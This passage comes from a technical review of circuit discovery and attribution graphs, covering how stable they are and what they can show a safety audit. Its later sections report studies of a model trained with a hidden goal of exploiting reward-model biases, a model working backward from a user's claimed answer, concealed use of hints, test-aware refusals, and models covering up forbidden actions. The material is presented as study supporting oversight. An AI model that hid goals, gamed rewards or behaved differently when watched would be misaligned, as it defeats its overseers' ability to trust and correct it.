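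To measure the result, Méloux and colleagues repeated entire searches on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One method was bootstrapping, which draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, until the new set is the same size. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) instead changed the form of a task, for example by using three people rather than two in the IOI sentences.

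Both studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of the same size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

| What changed between searches | Study | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.56 (average) |
| New prompts of the same kind | Méloux and colleagues | 0.79 (average) |
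| Wording of the prompts | Méloux and colleagues | 0.80 (average) |
| Search settings, largest differences | Méloux and colleagues | 0.07–0.09 |
| New words from the same frequency band | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.39–0.80 (model averages) |
| New words from a different band | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.37–0.76 (model averages) |
| ACDC or EAP-IG as the search method | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | 0.28–0.60 |
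| Form of the task | Rai and colleagues | 0.45–0.55 (medians) |
| New animacy prompts | Punzo and colleagues | 0.8–1.0 |

Two random circuits that each contain a share $p$ of the model's edges have an expected overlap of about $p/(2-p)$. This is 0.18 for the smallest Pythia model, whose circuits contain 31% of the edges, but only 0.014 for the largest. An overlap of 0.39 in the largest model is much higher than chance, although it means that two circuits share only about 56% of their edges.

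Oddly, bootstrapping changed the circuits more than entirely new prompts did. Méloux and colleagues think this suggests that the general mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts. The difference probably also arises because a bootstrapped set leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information than a new set of the same size. The average for reworded prompts also covers fewer tasks, because the researchers didn't reword the agreement prompts.

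The lowest overlaps come from very small circuits. On Greater-Than, two combinations of settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that had only three edges in common. Both disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so these settings found quite different circuits that worked about equally well. On IOI, a circuit with nine edges and one with six shared a single edge, but both disagreed with the model on more than two-thirds of prompts, so their low overlap doesn't show that a successful circuit could take many forms.

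Source-level evaluation of a circuit keeps every outgoing edge of a component if at least one of them is in the circuit, whereas edge-level evaluation keeps only the chosen edges. In the copying study, the edges shared by all five sets of words had higher accuracy under source-level evaluation than under edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Two circuits with the same components but different edges would get identical source-level scores, so these scores aren't evidence that the edges are right.

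### Keeping the edges that recur

Bootstrapping can also help researchers decide which edges to keep. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, researchers calculated EAP-IG scores on ten bootstrapped sets of prompts. Of the edges with non-negligible average scores, 9.1% changed sign between sets for IOI in GPT-2 small, as did 6.5% for multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model. An edge that changes sign seems to help the task in one sample and hurt it in another. The researchers therefore calculated the interval

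$$\mu_e \pm z\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the average and standard deviation of an edge's score over $\tau$ sets, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. They kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a chosen threshold.

This interval is too narrow to show that an edge's sign is reliable. The standard deviation across bootstrapped sets already estimates the uncertainty in the score. Dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ gives the uncertainty in the average over $\tau$ bootstrap runs, which shrinks toward zero as more runs are added. If the average and standard deviation are both 1, ten runs give an interval from 0.38 to 1.62, which excludes zero. Without the division, the interval is −0.96 to 2.96, which includes zero, so the sign is uncertain.

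The filter had a mixed effect on faithfulness. On validation data, it improved CPR, which measures how well circuits do the task, in all six combinations of task and model. But CMD, which measures the distance from the full model, got worse in four of them. For IOI in the Qwen model, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28. Presumably some of the deleted edges have inconsistent signs but still affect the model's answers.

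*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches, or at least five per condition for models with a billion parameters or more, and keeping the edges found in most of them. This takes a lot of computation. The study's 75 searches used about 736 hours of GPU time. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average overlap and the variation in error under bootstrapping, and showing how the circuit changes with the search settings and the type of ablation.

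Choosing the best-scoring circuit from repeated searches is less reliable. Geng and colleagues ran four search methods with 30 random seeds per task. When they replaced the missing signals with averages in one group of EAP-IG circuits, the worse of two equal-sized circuits had the better faithfulness score in 46.2% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### Several circuits in one small network

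More data can't make the answer unique if a network contains several circuits that work equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) demonstrates this with a small network trained to compute XOR. The researchers ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network. They also listed the 56 logical formulas for XOR up to a certain complexity. According to the summary in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, several circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms matched the network's internal behaviour. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

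A hand-built example shows how this can happen. Let the inputs $x$ and $y$ be 0 or 1, and let four neurons compute

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x-y),\quad h_2=\text{ReLU}(y-x),\quad h_3=\text{ReLU}(x+y),\quad h_4=\text{ReLU}(x+y-1).$$

The network adds $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$ and answers "true" if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Keeping only $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives the right answer on all four inputs, and so does keeping only $h_3$ and $h_4$. These two circuits share no neurons and use different methods, so each leaves out half of what the network does. The first checks whether either input exceeds the other, and the second adds the inputs and subtracts 2 when both are 1.

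If $h_3$ and $h_4$ were instead copies of $h_1$ and $h_2$, with all four added together, there would again be several perfect circuits, but they would all use the same method. A researcher could swap a neuron for its copy without changing anything. A network with several circuits therefore doesn't necessarily have several mechanisms.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series of posts on another small logic network, looks for tests that can distinguish such circuits. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. The researchers then tested whether the rest of the network could restore the right answer without the circuit, and whether disturbing the rest of the network spoiled the answer. One set of neurons scored best on both tests. But several sets of edges among those neurons remained tied, so the tests identified the graph's nodes but not its edges.

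Larger networks also have many places where a circuit can be cut. A figure in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) marks several sets of edges in a tiny transformer, each necessary and sufficient for the output. Information passes through the network in stages, so restoring all the relevant signals at either an earlier or a later stage determines the answer.

### One mechanism or several

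*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly argues that different circuits can be samples from the same mechanism. A circuit found with one set of random words had 99% to 102% of its original accuracy on another set from the same frequency band. Adding edges found for only one set to the edges shared by all five sets also helped on the other sets, where the average gain was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original set. In the four larger models, edges found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy missing with the shared edges alone. The edges that vary therefore seem largely interchangeable.

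To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules. A cue at the start determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised table. In six models, ablating attention heads in the later layers broke copying but not table lookup, and ablating the MLPs there did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

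Rai and colleagues found much less agreement when they changed the form of a task. They compared 136 pairs of task variants across three models, using circuits with the top 5% of edges. Both circuits worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs, while just one did in 86 pairs and neither did in seven. In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and has to name the contents of one box. A circuit in Qwen2.5 7B for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The overlap between circuits did not predict well whether they would transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for those that transferred one way.

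They also showed that one faithful circuit can merge two mechanisms. The circuit for the box task scored only 0.12 on addition, and the addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task. Yet a search on an equal mixture of both tasks produced a circuit that scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition. Of its edges, 28% were in both original circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. If a researcher presented the mixed-task circuit as a graph of how the model adds, more than half of its edges would probably be spurious.

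These studies are compatible, because changing how common the words are leaves the copying rule the same, while changing a sentence's structure may require different steps. But a circuit can fail to transfer even if the model uses the same mechanism on both sets of prompts. The search leaves out any edge that carries the same signal in the original and corrupted inputs, so the circuit can fail on prompts where that signal varies.

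Successful transfer doesn't prove a single mechanism either. In the XOR example, both circuits answer every input correctly using different methods. Swapping internal values is a better test if done before the model has computed the answer. The copying study swapped the residual stream between prompts from different frequency bands, and the output followed the swapped-in value at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But these results come from late layers, including the last layer in three of the five models, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the swap reveals little about how the model found it.

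The shared edges themselves provide stronger evidence. In the largest model, all 25 heads with the attention pattern of induction heads belong to the shared core, which fits the known mechanism for copying. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't establish that the model also has independent routes that can stand in for each other, and that testing this would require ablating several circuits separately and together. Swapping the routes' intermediate values would then show whether they compute the same thing.

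### Stable errors and unstable connections

Repeating a search can reveal random errors, but not errors that occur every time. For instance, searches that use zero ablation could consistently keep the edges of a component whose output is constant. An interference weight is even more stable, because it depends only on the model's weights, not on the prompts.

New prompts can also share a flaw with the old ones. Bootstrapping can't expose the wrong pronoun rule if the two people in every IOI sentence have different genders. The false edge from hunger to "-self" would probably recur in any large sample of similar text. Punzo and colleagues got nearly the same circuits from three samples, but all their prompts used one sentence template, and the circuits worked better on some related tasks than on others.

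Real connections can also be unstable across repeated searches if the model has interchangeable routes. Suppose there are three such routes and each search keeps one at random. In three searches, there is a 2/9 chance (about 22%) that each finds a different route. A majority vote would then leave all three out of the final graph, even though the model uses them.

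## What a safety audit can learn from a graph

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study a language model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had built the model to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its training text included a fictional Oxford study that listed these biases, such as a preference for poems followed by a rhyme about the poem. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit others that were described only in the training text, including the one about poems.

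Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only at mentions of the study or its biases. But it was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject. When they removed the labels that mark who is speaking, it was active for only one of the same 100 messages, a request for a poem. Five related features followed the same pattern, though one of them was active in only 19% of the conversations.

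They then drew graphs for three of the model's odd behaviors. In the graph for a poem, features for conversations feed the bias features, which combine with poetry features to activate features for adding something to a finished text. Inhibiting the bias features lowered the probability of the extra rhyme from about 48% to 12%.

The second graph came from a question about law schools, which the model tends to answer with unrelated civic advice added. In 50 sampled answers, the model told the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime 42% of the time and encouraged them to vote 56% of the time. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these figures to 6% and 0%. The 6% is only three answers out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

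The third habit was recommending chocolate for soup, which the model had learned directly in training. The path through the bias features was weak. Features for herbs and other recipe subjects promoted "chocolate" more strongly, so the model had apparently acquired a separate habit of mentioning chocolate whenever it discussed food. Steering the bias features negatively still changed the answer to "vegetables". Auditors who stopped at the hidden goal would therefore have found a real cause of this answer but missed the larger one.

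These experiments are good evidence that the bias features affect what the model writes, but weaker evidence that an auditor could discover an unknown goal, because Lindsey and colleagues already knew the goal. The transcoder's training text also included the fictional study, which probably helped it learn a feature for the biases. Auditors of an ordinary model wouldn't know which of 10 million features to look for.

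Lindsey and colleagues had a similar advantage when they caught Haiku inventing a calculation, because they chose the prompts with a clear guess about the result. Haiku had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and the user claimed to have worked out an answer of 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, the number that makes the answer 4. The graph shows Haiku working backward, with edges from the user's 4 and from features for dividing by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's working changed to match it. But the graph doesn't show why Haiku used the user's answer, because it holds attention patterns fixed.

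### Detecting errors from a graph's shape

Reading graphs by hand is slow, so some researchers train classifiers to do it. Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, studied a model that answers questions using retrieved documents. They drew graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of three question sets, merging the features at each token into one node. The graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and more connections, and to depend less on a single node.

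Guo and colleagues trained a classifier on half of the graphs and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and checked whether it gave "Yes" a higher probability than "No". The classifier's accuracy was 11.53% higher on average. This may be a relative increase, because they elsewhere describe a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. They also call wrong answers "unfaithful", although a wrong answer can faithfully reflect bad reasoning.

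The rise to 61.6% came from strengthening attention within the question and weakening attention to the documents in early layers. Guo and colleagues made these changes because their graphs suggested that wrong answers relied too heavily on text that only superficially matched the question. The improvement supports that diagnosis, but it doesn't test individual edges.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to detect written reasoning that doesn't match how a model reached its answer. In each sentence of the reasoning, the method picks a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows. It draws a small attribution graph for these tokens and compresses the graph into a list of numbers. It then compares the sequence of lists with a second sequence,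 taken from the model's activity as it processes the written sentences, and treats a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

The table gives the accuracy of this method, the most accurate alternative and random guessing. One alternative adds mistakes to the reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes.

| Questions | Shen and colleagues | Most accurate alternative | Random guessing |
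|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | 57.5% (adding mistakes) | 42.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% (earlier graph method) | 43.3% |
| Mathematics | 77.0% | 73.7% (AI judge) | 43.2% |
| Biology | 78.0% | 70.2% (AI judge) | 35.7% |

The earlier graph method traced every token and ran out of memory on the logic and biology questions. The new method beat the best alternative by only 1.4 to 4.2 points on F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms. It also transferred badly to and from mathematics, where its F1 was usually less than half of what it scored when trained on the test subject.

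The accuracy figures measure agreement with people who labelled the reasoning according to set criteria, such as whether it seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance. Those people could not observe the model's computation. The method learned from labelled examples, while the AI judge followed a written rubric, so some of its advantage may come from the training rather than the graphs.

A classifier can work even if its graphs contain many false edges. Suppose a transcoder always merges three steps of reasoning into one. Every path is then too short, but the paths for correct answers may still be longer than those for wrong ones. High accuracy is evidence that the graphs are useful for detecting errors, but an auditor can't infer from that accuracy that a particular edge is real.

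Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers contain unfaithful reasoning, and a detector correctly classifies 78% of the faithful answers and 78% of the unfaithful ones. It would catch 78 of the 100 unfaithful answers but also flag 2,178 faithful ones, so only about 3.5% of its warnings would be correct. The detector could still help an auditor decide which answers to examine first.

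### False alarms and missed mechanisms

Auditors can also get false alarms when they compare a model before and after further training. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small Gemma model to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without. They then applied cross-layer transcoders made for the original model, expecting them to fail wherever training had added new computation. The failures were concentrated in layers 20 to 23.

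The part of the change specific to hints was about a tenth as large as the total, and the transcoders could not separate it from harmless changes in the format of the answers. An auditor who treated all the new computation as concealment would mostly be looking at formatting. Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of failures was nearly the same for correct and wrong hints, with a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever they contain, but format changes could also produce a high correlation if they dominate both patterns.

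A spurious edge can also make a dangerous model look safe. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request only because it has recognised a test, but the graph shows an edge from a feature for harm to the refusal. The auditor may conclude that the model would refuse real users too. The auditor at least knows which edge to check, and can inhibit the harm feature or rewrite the request so that it doesn't resemble a test.

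When an edge is hidden, the auditor has no such starting point. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives an example in which a hidden edge would matter. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly. When the researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature to reduce the model's attention to the correct option. Inhibiting that one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

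A standard attribution graph would have no edge for this interaction because it treats the attention pattern as fixed. It might show why the model chose the wrong letter once its attention had moved, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model didn't know the answer. The researchers found the mechanism because they were looking at attention. They also had a visible symptom, since the model had answered the same questions correctly without the added sentence. An auditor searching for a behaviour that hasn't appeared yet has no symptom to start from.

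Finding a mechanism is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, either Haiku didn't plan or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, and the graphs don't show which. If an auditor were looking for a feature for deceiving the user instead of one for a planned rhyme like "rabbit", the same success rate would leave about half of the cases unresolved.

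### Estimating what pruning removed

Auditors can estimate how many important edges pruning has deleted by testing a random sample of them. The numbers here are an illustration, not results from a real audit. Suppose pruning removes 500,000 edges, and an edge matters if ablating it changes the probability of the model's answer by at least one percentage point. If a share $p$ of the pruned edges matter, the chance that $n$ randomly chosen edges include none of them is about

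$$(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest plausible share at 95% confidence, $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. With 300 edges tested, $p$ is about 1%, the limit given earlier, so as many as 5,000 of the pruned edges could matter. If one of the 300 did matter, the limit would rise to about 1.6%, or 7,900 edges.

| Edges tested, none of which matters | Pruned edges that could still matter |
|---|---|
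| 300 | 5,000 |
| 3,000 | 500 |
| 30,000 | 50 |
| 225,000 | 5 |

The last two rows correct for the sample being a noticeable part of the whole. If only one pruned edge matters, the auditor has to test 475,000 pruned edges to have a 95% chance of finding it. At one second per test, this would take five and a half days for a single prompt. Random sampling is useful for estimating how much a graph leaves out, but it's a poor way to search for a mechanism that depends on a few edges.

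An auditor could sample more heavily from edges that narrowly missed the pruning threshold, where important ones are probably more common. The auditor would then need separate estimates for these edges and the rest. If 10,000 edges were close to the threshold and the auditor tested 300 of them and found no effect, at most about 100 of the 10,000 would matter, but the result wouldn't apply to the other 490,000 pruned edges. No sample of pruned edges covers connections that were never in the full graph, such as those that act through attention or end in an error node.

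Testing edges one at a time also misses edges that matter only in combination. Half a million edges form about 125 billion pairs, too many to test separately. Auditors can instead ablate a random half of the pruned edges together and repeat this with new random halves. If two edges can replace each other, each round has a one in four chance of removing both, so 11 rounds have about a 96% chance of doing so at least once. A set of five edges that can all replace one another would need 95 rounds for a similar chance, because each round has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five.

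Large groups make the result hard to interpret. Removing 250,000 edges may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the backups, or the effects of different edges may cancel out. Groups of 10% would disrupt the model less, but the auditor would then need about 300 rounds for the same 95% chance of removing both edges of a given pair together. If removing a group has an effect, the auditor can split the group repeatedly to find the edges responsible.

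### What a formal guarantee covers

A formal guarantee covers every case within stated limits, rather than a sample of them. For a circuit, it might be a proof that the circuit's output stays within a certain distance of the full model's output on every input in a given range.

The simplest way to prove such a statement is to check every case, which is possible for the XOR network because it has only 16 inputs. The lookup-table transcoder would pass this check despite its wrong graph, because even a strict guarantee about outputs doesn't cover the mechanism.

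To cover the mechanism, the statement has to include interventions. For the XOR network, one could require that any change to the four first-layer values has the same effect on the second layer of the network and of the transcoder. The lookup table would fail this test because its answer doesn't depend on those values.

Checking every case is impossible for a language model, but bounds can sometimes replace it. Suppose a feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 0.5. For every model input in a chosen range, the edges in the graph contribute at least 3 in total, and each of the 1,000 edges left out contributes between −0.002 and +0.002. The missing edges can therefore lower the total by at most 2, which leaves it at 1 or more, so the feature is active throughout the range. This bound covers every combination of the missing edges, which testing them one at a time can't do.

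If each missing edge could contribute up to 0.003 in either direction, the total could fall to 0 and there would be no guarantee. In practice, many contributions would probably cancel, but the bound has to allow for the worst case. Uncertainty about one layer's values also widens the bounds for the next, so these bounds quickly become too loose to be useful in a deep network. They also hold only for the chosen range of inputs, and the feature may behave differently if an unusual prompt takes the model outside that range.

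### What an audit report could state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should treat explanations of a network as statistical estimates, compare them with alternatives and report their uncertainty. An audit report could do this for each claim that depends on a graph. The table uses invented figures to show what the report might include for one such claim.

| Item | Example |
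|---|---|
| Claim | Features for "this is a test" make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests |
| Meaning of an edge | Direct effect on one prompt, with attention fixed |
| Inputs | 200 prompts drawn at random from 10,000 test conversations |
| Ablation | Source feature set to its average over other prompts |
| Spurious edges | 4 of 100 tested edges had no effect (95% interval: 1% to 10%) |
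| Hidden edges | None of 300 tested pruned edges mattered (upper limit: 1%) |
| Unexplained share | 30% of the input to the graph's nodes comes from errors or deleted nodes |

A claim in a safety audit has to be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The model detects tests" could mean that the model has a feature for tests, that this feature affects refusals, or that the model would comply if it believed the user was real. Only the last directly answers the safety question, and testing it requires an experiment on the model's outputs. Lindsey and colleagues also regard effects on outputs as the most important check, because the choice of layers to patch can guarantee some of the effects on features.

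How widely an audit's claim applies depends on the inputs tested. If none of 200 random prompts shows a mechanism, it could still occur in about 1.5% of similar conversations, or 15,000 in a million. If the auditor chose the prompts because their graphs were easy to read, the results can't provide a valid estimate for other conversations. The audit report should therefore state how many prompts the auditor tried and how many produced a usable graph.

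The report should also give the number of features examined, because an auditor who checks many features for an association with deception will find some by chance. The dead-salmon result came from running many tests without correcting for their number. Choosing the features on one set of prompts and testing them on another would help.

The spurious-edge rate in the table also depends on which edges the auditor tested. If the auditor tested only the 100 strongest, the rate for weaker edges could be much higher. Repeating the search would show which edges are stable. A second team could also repeat the whole analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a brain-imaging study in which different groups reached different results from the same data and question.

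### Audits that don't need a complete graph

Some recent audit tools don't draw connections at all. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used this tool while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The researchers checked their findings with independent methods.

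A description of this kind can indicate that a model has recognised a test, but not which later steps depend on that recognition. It can also be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly require the description to be true. An auditor still needs an intervention to show that the recognition changes the model's behaviour.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the individual neurons of models before and after further training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had added. The comparison uses the model's own neurons, so no transcoder can introduce false features, but the auditor may still misinterpret a neuron. The method also requires the earlier version of the model.

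Two large research groups have shifted their priorities towards practical safety work. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models towards solving particular safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had developed attribution graphs. That team had long aimed to explain models completely by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

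One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to develop and use monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is the need to investigate actual incidents, including cases where models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and an auditor can sometimes find this out without a complete account of the model's connections.
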